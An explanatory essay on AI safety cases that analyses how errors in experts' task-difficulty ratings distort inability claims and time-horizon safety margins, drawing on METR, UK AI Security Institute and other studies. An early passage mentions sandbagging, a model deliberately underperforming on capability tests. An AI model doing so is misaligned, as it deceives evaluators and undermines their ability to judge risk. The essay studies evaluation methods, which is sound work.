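# When expert difficulty ratings suffice as evidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

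## Inability claims and the two ways to say how hard a task is

An inability claim is the claim that an AI model is too weak at some task to cause a specified serious harm, even with its safeguards removed. Companies that build the most capable models have relied on such claims when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. The developer usually supports the claim by giving the model tasks related to the harm and showing that it fails them or passes only the easy ones. How reassuring this result is depends on how hard the tasks are. An expert can read a task and rate its difficulty quickly and cheaply, while timing skilled people as they attempt it is slow and expensive, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Evaluators therefore use ratings for many of their tasks. Ratings can be wrong, so evaluators need to know how large an error would undermine the safety conclusion.

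### From a feared harm to a test result

Inability claims are part of a document that safety engineers call a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators in nuclear power and aviation already write them. The burden of proof is on the developer, because the reader assumes the system is unsafe until given an argument that it is safe.

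*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make that an AI system is safe into four kinds. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument holds that it could not do so given the measures that contain it, and a trustworthiness argument holds that it could but would not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability arguments, and expect these to be the first to fail as models improve. They reason that a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably already have some of the dangerous capabilities.

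The inability argument starts with a red team, a group that takes the attacker's side. The team lists the ways in which users, or the AI system itself, could cause the harm if nothing restrained the system. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe, testable tasks chosen so that a system unable to do them should also be unable to carry out the dangerous plan. Letting a model try to help build a bioweapon would be irresponsible, so Clymer and colleagues suggest, as one example, testing whether it can score above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For an AI system that breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal another model, their example is spotting authentication vulnerabilities from a list of relevant information.

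The developer then tests the model on the proxy tasks. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure doesn't rule the ability out, because the prompt may have been poor or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to fine-tune the model first by training it further on demonstrations of people doing the tasks. If the model still fails, then to support the inability claim the developer must also argue that this training would have brought the ability out if the model had it, that the model will stay this weak for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is good enough at finding routes to the harm to compete with real attackers and with the system itself.

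Developers define how weak a model must be by setting capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say the risk calls for stronger safeguards. METR, an evaluation non-profit, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most set such thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has two. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still under development. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "critical capability levels", and added "tracked capability levels" in April 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had placed its earlier models at High in cybersecurity, announced that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in that area, so it could no longer make an inability claim at that threshold.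 The company was by then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Thresholds like these are mostly descriptions in words, so developers need a way to connect them to test scores. The most detailed attempt to do this is for cyberattacks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) break down the objective that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their running example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with little or no knowledge of security, who has a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The worry is that the AI system would let this person find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one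 to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to examine at least the easiest risk models, since a system that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks that still do serious damage is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Their proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the contestant must break into a prepared computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The evaluators can run the model alone, run it with a person giving hints, or compare how people do with and without its help. The inability claim stands if the model does not raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level on either set.

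### Where difficulty enters

That comparison requires knowing how an apprentice would do on the tasks. Goemans and colleagues think the ideal way to find out is an experiment that scores real non-experts and apprentices on the tasks while letting them search the internet. The researchers also accept expert estimates of how well each kind of attacker would perform, but they set no limit on how far an estimate may differ from what an experiment would find.

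If a model fails a test task, the failure is reassuring only if the task is no harder than the dangerous work, since a model that cannot solve a ten-hour puzzle may still manage a two-hour attack. If the model passes, the inability claim can still hold, but only if the task is much easier than the dangerous work. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task so that the developer can see how far the model's best performance falls short of what the dangerous task requires.

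Either way, the developer is comparing the difficulty of the proxy task with that of the harmful act. Developers can time people on the proxy task, but they usually have to judge the difficulty of the harmful act, because they can't ask volunteers to carry it out. Timing therefore makes only the estimate for the proxy task more reliable.

A proxy task can also match its target in difficulty without predicting performance on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that performance on safe stand-ins does not always predict what happens in real decisions, and proposes measuring how similar a proxy is to its target before generalising from it. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found this problem in a published inability argument. They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did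 poorly on its developer's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same ability in deployment. Better difficulty figures would not have made the evidence for the second claim as strong as the evidence for the first.

### Difficulty ratings and timed baselines

A difficulty rating is an expert's judgement of how hard a task is, made without timing anyone on it. It can be an estimate of the time a skilled person would need, a tier such as "novice" or "expert", or the amount of experience the task demands. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, has used all three. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, sorts cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need, and separately charts progress on cyber tasks by how long experts think they would take.

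Tiers are convenient, but organisations define the same tier names differently. An apprentice-level task at the UK AI Security Institute requires less than a year of experience. For Goemans and colleagues, an apprentice has one to three years, and *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses about the same range. "The model fails apprentice-level tasks" therefore means different things depending on who says it. Time estimates at least share a unit, but an estimate of two hours is still ambiguous unless it specifies who is doing the task.

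A timed baseline is the measured time and success rate of people, called baseliners, whom evaluators pay to attempt the task under recorded conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR does it. For most of its longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio, discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. Across the whole study, baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average. A baseline of this kind therefore includes a record of who the people were, what they had to work with and how many of them failed.

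Both kinds of number end up in the same place. Kwa and colleagues summarise a model by its time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For the 50% horizon they fit the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success on a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that equals one half when its input is zero, so a model has even odds on a task whose human time t equals its horizon h. Nothing in the formula marks where t came from. Kwa and colleagues had timed baselines for 148 of their 169 tasks and used researchers' estimates for the other 21. The mix can lean much further the other way. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability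 advancing?*, from May 2026, the evaluators had timed experts on somewhat more than a third of their cyber tasks. The rest carried expert estimates, which the institute acknowledges could be too high or too low.

### One task by both routes

In an invented example, the task is a small web application on an isolated server. The application has a flaw in how it resets passwords, and anyone who finds the flaw can log in as the administrator and read the flag.

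To rate the task, an experienced security tester reads the description and the intended solution, thinks about similar flaws, and writes "two hours". This takes a few minutes. The evaluator now has a number, but doesn't know how much other experts would disagree with it or what share of competent people would fail to find the flaw at all. Unless someone asked, the evaluator also doesn't know what kind of worker the tester had in mind, or what tools that worker would have.

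For the baseline, the evaluator hires five security professionals and gives each up to eight hours. Three find the flag, after 1.5, 3 and 6 hours. One gives up after four hours and one runs out of time. Following METR's method, the evaluator takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the cube root of their product, 27, or three hours. The ordinary average would be 3.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because human completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with a long tail of slow finishers, and because it predicts models' performance better. The evaluator therefore records the task as three hours long, with a success rate of three in five.

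Those five attempts took 22.5 hours of paid professional work, not counting recruiting people, building the environment and checking the recordings. The whole METR study took more than 800 baselines and 2,529 hours.

The three-hour figure is also imperfect, because it leaves out the two people who failed. Kwa and colleagues defend leaving out failures by arguing that many of their baseliners failed for reasons that do not apply to a model: they lacked the expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme made it worth moving on to another task. They also concede that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, at which often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. In the invented case, the two people who failed had spent four and eight hours on the task. Including those times would raise the figure to about 3.9 hours, which would still be too low because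 neither person had finished.

The figure also depends heavily on who attempted the task. When Kwa and colleagues gave issues from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The three-hour figure comes from three particular professionals, and an attacker who knew the software well might need a fraction of that time. Goemans and colleagues also caution that paid participants may not share a real attacker's motivation or practical constraints. When few people attempt each task, chance can affect the result too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists noisy human baselines, and a comparison that reverses on two of five tasks, among the open objections to one inability argument.

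Still, the baseline showed that two hours was probably too low, which the rating alone could not have shown. Suppose the developer's capability threshold is work that takes a professional eight hours, and the model stops succeeding at about the level of this task. The threshold is then four times as hard as anything the model can do according to the expert's rating, but less than three times as hard according to the measured time.

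## How errors in difficulty ratings change what a failed test shows

In the invented password task, an expert's rating put the capability threshold at four times the difficulty the model could manage, but measuring how long professionals took lowered that to less than three times. The safety margin of the inability claim is this ratio of the difficulty at the threshold to the difficulty at which the model stops succeeding. The effect of any rating error on the margin follows algebraically from the curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to models' test results.

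### Success rates beyond the time horizon

With σ written out, the curve for a model's chance of success p is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

As before, h is the model's time horizon, t the task's human time and β the slope. The logarithms are natural ones. Let T be the time a person would need for work at the capability threshold. The safety margin is then M = T/h, and putting T in place of t gives the model's chance of doing threshold-level work:

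p = 1/(1 + M^β)

This chance never reaches zero. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and a ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. At that slope, a model has a 23% chance of success at a fourfold margin, 9% at a 14-fold margin and just under 2% at a 120-fold margin. A 9% chance may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, because at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 62% of the time.

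Real attempts at the same task are not independent, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if they were independent, but a model with a horizon below the threshold may still solve some threshold-length tasks every time. A large margin is useful partly because the margin describes only tasks of typical difficulty for their length.

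### How a rating error enters the margin

Suppose an expert gives a task the rating r when its true human time is t. The rating can be split into three parts:

log r = log t + b + e

The rating bias, b, is an error that all the ratings in the set share. The rating scatter, e, differs from task to task and averages zero. Both are logarithms, so each multiplies the true time by a factor. For example, if the experts rate every task at half its true time, b is −log 2. An underrated task is one that is harder than its rating.

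Leave scatter aside for the moment. An evaluator who fits the curve to ratings has log r where log t should be. Since log t = log r − b, the curve becomes

p = σ(β(log h + b − log r))

and its halfway point lies at log h + b. An underrating by some factor therefore shortens the reported horizon by exactly that factor. The slope β stays the same, so the curve looks as good a fit as before and gives the evaluator no warning.

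The threshold comes with an error of its own, because someone has to judge how long the dangerous work would take a person. Call that error b_T, so that the judged time is log T + b_T. The margin the developer sees is the difference between the two figures:

apparent log margin = (log T + b_T) − (log h + b)

The true log margin is log T − log h. Rearranging gives

true log margin = apparent log margin + b − b_T

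In the password example, the rating was two hours and the measured time was three, so b is log(2/3). If the eight-hour threshold is right, b_T is zero and the true margin is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7.

If b and b_T are equal, they cancel, so experts who underrate the proxy tasks and the dangerous work by the same factor still get the margin right, even though both of their time estimates are wrong. This is a reason to have the same people rate both the tasks and the work, with the same kind of worker in mind.

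However, it is hard to rely on the two biases cancelling. A large margin means that the tasks at the model's limit are much shorter than the threshold work, and bias can vary with length. The annotators whose ratings Kwa and colleagues checked had underrated some short software fixes by a factor of 8.4 and longer ones hardly at all. If the developer's ratings follow a similar pattern, b is large and negative while b_T is close to zero, and the developer overstates the margin by a factor of almost 8.4.

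Timing only the proxy tasks can also introduce an error where the rating errors would have cancelled out. Suppose experts underrate everything tenfold and the true margin is five. If the developer uses ratings for both the proxy tasks and the threshold, the margin still comes out as five. If the evaluator times the proxy tasks but keeps the rating for the threshold, the margin appears to be one half, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model has passed the threshold. That mistake errs on the side of caution, but if the experts had overrated everything tenfold, timing only the proxy tasks would have made a true margin of five appear to be 50.

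### Which errors give false reassurance

Underrating a proxy task's difficulty can make a model look weaker than it is, whether the model passes or fails. Suppose experts correctly set the threshold at eight hours of skilled work, but rate a proxy task at 30 minutes when it takes a skilled person four hours. If the model fails, the developer infers that it can't do half an hour of skilled work and is at least 16 times short of the threshold, but the failure shows only that the model struggles with four-hour tasks, at half the threshold. If the model passes, the developer records a success on an easy task, even though the model has done four hours of skilled work.

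Experts can also make the opposite error and rate a 30-minute task at four hours. A model that fails the task is then weaker than the developer believes, and a model that passes appears to have an ability it may lack. The developer may pay for safeguards it doesn't need or hold back a harmless model, but this error won't make it miss a dangerous one. When two ratings for a proxy task are plausible, an evaluator should therefore record the longer one. For the dangerous work itself, the evaluator should record the shorter one, because b_T enters the equation with a minus sign and overrating how long the attack would take inflates the margin.

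The same ratio of times can represent very different gaps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relation between log human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

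This makes overrating less safe than the algebra implies. Suppose a model's true limit is three minutes, the dangerous work takes 30 minutes, and experts overrate both tenfold. The biases cancel, so the tenfold margin is correct. But the ratings place the gap between 30 minutes and five hours, where it would be a serious obstacle, although a modest improvement in the model would close the real gap between three and 30 minutes. Developers should report both times as well as their ratio. The shape of the curve is also uncertain, because experts supplied 29% of the task times behind it and their errors may have produced part of the bend.

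### Why more tasks remove scatter but not bias

METR (2026) measured how noisy task times are in a March note on its modelling assumptions. For tasks that had both an earlier estimate and later successful baselines, 80% of the estimates fell within about fourfold of the true length. Single baseline attempts were somewhat more accurate, with 80% within about threefold. In the terms used here, e has a standard deviation of 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single baselines.

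Scatter of that size makes one rating nearly useless, but averaging over more tasks reduces it, because the standard deviation of an average of n independent errors is that of a single error divided by √n. With 25 rated tasks near the model's limit, the average error would be within about 1.3-fold four times out of five, and with 100 tasks within about 1.14-fold. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias the raters share, so a shared 8.4-fold underrating would still be 8.4-fold with 100 tasks.

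To test how scatter affects METR's main result, Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times, repeated this 10,000 times, and recalculated when AI systems would reach a one-month horizon. METR (2026) reports in a January note on the method's limits that such noise had minimal effect on the results. This is good evidence about scatter but not about bias, because each task got its own random factor, so the tasks that became too long roughly offset those that became too short. To imitate a bias, the researchers would have had to multiply all the times by the same factor. They also looked at a date on a long trend, which depends much less on any one model's horizon than a safety margin does.

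In a more recent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) compared the two kinds of error. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals on the models' time horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Scatter in difficulty ratings causes some bias at the top end of a task set, where there are no tasks with longer times to balance the errors. METR points out that the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too long, so the strongest models' 50% horizons come out too high. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a measured horizon of about 12 hours, METR's rough correction with its standard curve lowers the horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR can't rule out a reduction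 anywhere from zero to 60%. This error makes the model look stronger than it is, so it doesn't weaken a claim that the model lacks a capability.

Random errors in the recorded times have the opposite effect on the 80% horizon. They lower it, because it is more sensitive to long tasks recorded as too short than to short tasks recorded as too long. METR suggests that the true values may be around 20% higher. An evaluator who reports 80% horizons, as the UK AI Security Institute does for cyber tasks, may therefore make models look slightly weaker than they are, even when the ratings have no bias.

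### Two margins and their expiry dates

Suppose a developer tests a model on short proxy tasks and finds that it stops succeeding at tasks rated at 20 minutes. The developer's two thresholds are a long attack that would take a skilled person 40 hours and a simpler one that would take 80 minutes. Assume both attack times are right. The apparent margins are then 120-fold and fourfold.

Suppose the experts underrated the proxy tasks 8.4-fold. The model's true limit would be 168 minutes, or 2.8 hours. The margin for the long attack drops from 120-fold to about 14-fold. That is still enough for the claim about that attack to hold, although the model's estimated chance of success rises from under 2% to 9%. The claim about the simpler attack is false, because the model's limit is twice the threshold. With the same slope as before, the model has about a 65% chance of succeeding at the 80-minute attack,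 rather than the 23% the ratings implied.

The surviving margin will run out sooner if models improve faster. If the horizon of the best models doubles every d days, a margin M lasts d × log₂M days. On METR's revised task suite, the doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table shows how many months each margin lasts at each of these rates.

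| Safety margin | Doublings left | At 196 days | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120-fold, from ratings | 6.9 | 44 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| 14-fold, after correction | 3.8 | 25 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| Fourfold, from ratings | 2.0 | 13 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 0.48, after correction | −1.1 | passed 7 months ago | passed 5 months ago | passed 3 months ago |

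Underrating difficulty by a factor of 8.4 shrinks the margin by three doublings, whatever its original size. Three doublings take about 20 months at the slowest pace and about nine at the fastest.

These dates apply to the developer's future models, because the tested model doesn't improve by itself, though users may find better prompts and tools for it. The expiry date is when a new frontier model should be expected to reach the threshold, so the developer needs to test again before then. Suppose it plans to retest in six months and wants to allow for an 8.4-fold underrating. At the 89-day pace, the best horizon grows about fourfold in that time, so the developer needs an apparent margin of about 35-fold today. At the 196-day pace, a 16-fold margin would be enough.

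The shorter doubling times seem safer to use. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and two later models exceeded that trend. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's finding concerns overall progress on tasks that are easy to measure, and horizons may not speed up by the same amount. If they doubled twice as fast as the 89-day figure implies, the 14-fold margin would last less than six months.

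### Four kinds of claim

Developers and evaluators use these measurements to argue that a model is far below a capability threshold, that it is just below the threshold, that it is weaker than a named group of people, or that models are improving at a certain rate. Rating errors affect these four claims differently.

For a model far below the threshold, bias in the ratings is the main danger. With a few dozen rated tasks, scatter adds an error of well under a factor of two, which hardly matters when the apparent margin is 120-fold. The developer needs a credible upper limit on how much the experts could have underrated the tasks' difficulty, and could get one by timing people on a sample of the tasks. If the margin exceeds that limit by enough to cover the progress expected before the next test, the ratings are good enough.

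Close to the threshold, errors that would be harmless elsewhere can change the conclusion. If only six rated tasks lie near the model's limit, scatter in the ratings alone leaves their average off by more than 1.7-fold one time in five. Timing people on the tasks would reduce this error but not others. METR estimates that the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in each direction, and found that equally reasonable curves gave 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 that differed by about 1.5-fold. A twofold margin is therefore within the method's error even when every task has a timed baseline, so replacing ratings with baselines would probably not be enough to support the claim that the model lacks the capability.

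Test suites also have too few tasks that frontier models fail. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. If a model passes nearly every task, the evaluator learns only the minimum length of its horizon. That sets a maximum for the margin, but a claim of inability needs a minimum.

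#### Weaker than a named human group

A claim such as "the model is less capable than a cybersecurity apprentice" includes human performance in its own wording. To test it, the evaluator needs a second curve for how often the group succeeds at tasks of each length, with its own horizon h_G and slope β_G. The model is weaker wherever its curve lies below the group's. The two curves cross at the time t* given by

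log t* = (β log h − β_G log h_G)/(β − β_G)

A time rating gives neither h_G nor β_G. It estimates how long a task takes, but not how many members of the group would ever finish it. An evaluator who has success rates for both the model and the group on the same tasks can compare those rates directly and doesn't need the times.

The comparison is also fragile because, when the two slopes are similar, the denominator is close to zero and a small change in the human results moves the crossing point a long way. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as this crossing point, using METR's human data, and finds that it doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that, by this measure, Claude had basically caught up with METR's baseliners. But if people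 with better incentives did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point would fall to 35.9 minutes, so whether the model was weaker than skilled people depended on how hard those people had tried.

METR's baseliners may well have underperformed. Kwa and colleagues applied their own method to the baseliners and found a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although the baseliners' contracts paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low.

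Underrated tasks can undermine such a claim even when experts rate by skill tier, which looks better suited to it because calling a task "apprentice-level" implies that apprentices can do it. If most apprentices also fail the task, a model's failure doesn't show that it is weaker than they are. The remaining option is to ask experts what share of the group would succeed, which Goemans and colleagues accept in their cyber template. The evaluator then compares the model's measured success rate with an estimate for humans, so there is no second rating error to cancel the first. Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks and experts expect apprentices to solve 40%. If apprentices would really solve 15%, the claim that the model is weaker is false, and the model's results would not reveal the error.

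An expert estimate can be enough when the gap between the model and the comparison group is huge, for instance when the model solves almost none of a set of tasks that apprentices are known to complete routinely at work. In other cases, a rating is not enough, and the evaluator has to test people from the group that the claim is about. METR, for example, describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, so its baselines would not support a claim about engineers who already know the system.

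#### Rates of progress

Claims about the rate of progress are the least sensitive to bias. If every rating is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time doesn't change. In the logistic curve, the log-odds of success on a given task are β(log h − log t), where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's time. Between two dates, the log-odds change by β times the change in log h, which doesn't depend on t.

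OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks estimated to take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those estimated to take four to eight. With METR's slope of about 0.86, the first rise implies a 3.4-fold longer time horizon and the second a 4.4-fold longer one. Neither figure would change if every task took people twice as long as estimated, but both would be wrong if the estimates drifted, for example if a task rated at two hours in March was rated at four in October.

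A constant error also changes forecasts little. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving a model's horizon would delay the predicted date at which models can complete one-month tasks by 0.6 years, while doubling the time it takes horizons to double would delay it by 4.8 years. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, but finds that this shifts the forecast by at most about a year. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

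Bias in time estimates distorts the trend in models' time horizons if the bias changes with task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks with times estimated by annotators, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. Their own tasks, most of which had measured times, gave a doubling time of 143 days for 2024 models. They suspect that the annotators underestimated the times for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later growth too steep.

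Even this kind of error has a limited effect over a long period. METR notes that its tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths. If the error grew steadily from zero for the shortest tasks to tenfold for the longest, the measured growth rate would change by only about a quarter.

Recent progress covers a much narrower range, so the same error matters more there. Estimates of recent progress also depend on the longest tasks, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its revised suite that take eight hours or more. If the estimates for the other 26 fall further below the true times as tasks get longer, models have been improving faster than the published doubling times indicate, and the margins in the table run out sooner. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the general problem that a systematic error in the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress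 sped up in 2025, and METR acknowledges this. ErnestScribbler adds that stronger baseliners may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress too slow. This related bias can't be tested with the available data.

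## Studies that compare experts' time estimates with measured times

The finding that annotators underestimated the time needed for short software fixes by a factor of 8.4 rests on only four tasks. Few studies have compared estimates with measured times for the same AI test tasks, so much of the evidence on how well experts judge difficulty comes from older research on software projects and school exams.

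### METR's check of SWE-bench Verified

The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from large open-source projects such as Django and matplotlib. Contractors estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, using four time bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. To get a single time for each problem, Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of each band's two ends, which gave 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours.

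To check the bands, METR's baseliners made seven attempts at six of the problems. The four problems marked as under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes. The two marked as one to four hours took between two and three hours, close to the assumed two hours.

Part of the 8.4-fold error comes from METR's conversion. The annotators said only "under 15 minutes", and METR got 3.9 minutes by treating that band as running from one minute to 15. The typical measured time was 2.2 times the top of the band, and the annotators were right about the problem that took eight minutes. They may also have been right about the others for the engineer they had in mind, who had a few hours to prepare. METR's baseliners didn't have those hours, and contractors can take many times as long as people who maintain the code.

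Four tasks is also a very small sample. If times within the band follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% confidence interval for the band's typical time runs from about six minutes to three hours. If the typical time were six minutes, the annotators' label would be correct. METR didn't time anyone on problems in the other two bands. The check is enough to show that annotators can severely underrate tasks, but not to estimate how often they do or by how much.

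The pattern does fit what happened when Kwa and colleagues calculated models' time horizons from the annotated times.

| Model | Horizon on METR's own tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min | 3.1 |
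| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min | 0.8 |

Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the time horizon grew about sixfold on METR's tasks but about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues attribute the steeper growth to annotators underestimating how long the easy problems take. A developer who relied on the annotations would have placed Claude 3 Opus nearly eight times further below a capability threshold than one who used METR's tasks, and would then have been surprised by how quickly later models closed the gap.

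The annotations may not account for the whole difference, because the two task sets contain different problems. The horizons of the two weakest models are also shorter than 3.9 minutes, the shortest time assigned to any problem, so they are extrapolated from the fitted curve.

### Financial spreadsheets that took longer than planned

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares estimated and measured times for much longer tasks. Each of the benchmark's 25 tasks requires a complete financial spreadsheet, such as a company valuation or an analysis of a takeover. A finance professional with investment banking experience, who had helped design the tasks, estimated how long they would take. Other professionals with two to five years' experience, who had not seen the tasks before, then completed ten of them, two of each type.

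The experts' estimates averaged 12.5 hours, but the work took an average of 18.3 hours, almost one and a half times as long. The error varied widely by type.

| Type of spreadsheet | Estimated hours | Measured hours | Measured time relative to middle of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked financial statements | 13–16 | 35 and 35 | 2.4 |
| Leveraged buyout | 11–15 | 19 and 21 | 1.5 |
| Merger | 12–16 | 17 and 20 | 1.3 |
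| Discounted cash flow | 8–10 | 11 and 11 | 1.2 |
| Lender's credit analysis | 10–12 | 6.5 and 7.5 | 0.6 |

About two thirds of the excess time came from the two tasks with linked financial statements. The other eight took only about 1.2 times as long as estimated, and the lender tasks took less time than estimated.

Krumdick and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The estimator had imagined efficient work in a familiar routine, but the analysts had to follow someone else's detailed scoring guide. Some tasks also required presentations or more detailed forecasts, which took time without making the analysis harder. The lender tasks went quickly partly because the analysts had just built the buyout spreadsheets, which use similar logic. This makes the measured times for the lender tasks less reliable, since they would probably have been longer if the analysts had done those tasks first.

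The analysts also worked without their usual plug-ins, which may have slowed them down. On the other hand, their work scored 77% on average, and graders thought one of the ten spreadsheets would need rebuilding from scratch. Producing reliable work every time might have taken longer.

Estimators sometimes overestimate times instead. Krumdick and colleagues also list figures for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks that require software tools. The estimated times for its tasks averaged 1.8 hours and the measured times averaged 1.4 hours, so the estimates were almost 30% too high on average.

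### What software companies have learned about their own estimates

Companies have compared estimated with actual effort for decades because they need to price and schedule work. Jørgensen (2014) reviewed this research in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* and found that software projects overran their estimates by about 30% on average, and that accuracy had hardly changed since the 1980s.

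Some of this bias arises because clients tend to choose low bids, so the projects that go ahead are disproportionately those whose effort the bidder underestimated. Jørgensen found no tendency to underestimate in work that companies did for themselves, where estimates were sometimes too high. Experts who rate AI test tasks don't bid for the work, so the 30% figure may overstate their bias.

Records of individual tasks are closer to what an evaluator needs. In The Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021), the researcher Derek Jones describes patterns across the few public datasets. One of these, SiP, contains 10,100 estimates by 22 developers over ten years, according to Jones. Another, which Jones and Nichols (2021) analysed in *The CESAW dataset*, covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects. A single equation often explains about half the variation in actual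 times:

actual time ≈ K × (estimated time)^0.9

The constant K differs between projects, so a correction that works for one set of tasks may not work for another. Because the exponent is below one, actual times rise more slowly than estimates. Developers therefore underestimate the tasks they expect to be short, relative to those they expect to be long. The distortion is mild, with the bias changing by a factor of two across a thousandfold range of estimates. In METR's SWE-bench check, a 31-fold difference in assumed times corresponded to a fourfold difference in measured times, which implies an exponent of about 0.4.

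Other research on time predictions has found the opposite pattern: people overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. Both patterns can appear in the same data, depending on whether one predicts actual times from estimates or estimates from actual times. On logarithmic scales, the exponents for these two predictions multiply to give the share of variation explained. If that share is one half and the first exponent is 0.9, the second is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A task that takes ten times as long then gets an estimate only about 3.6 times as long, so long tasks look underestimated.

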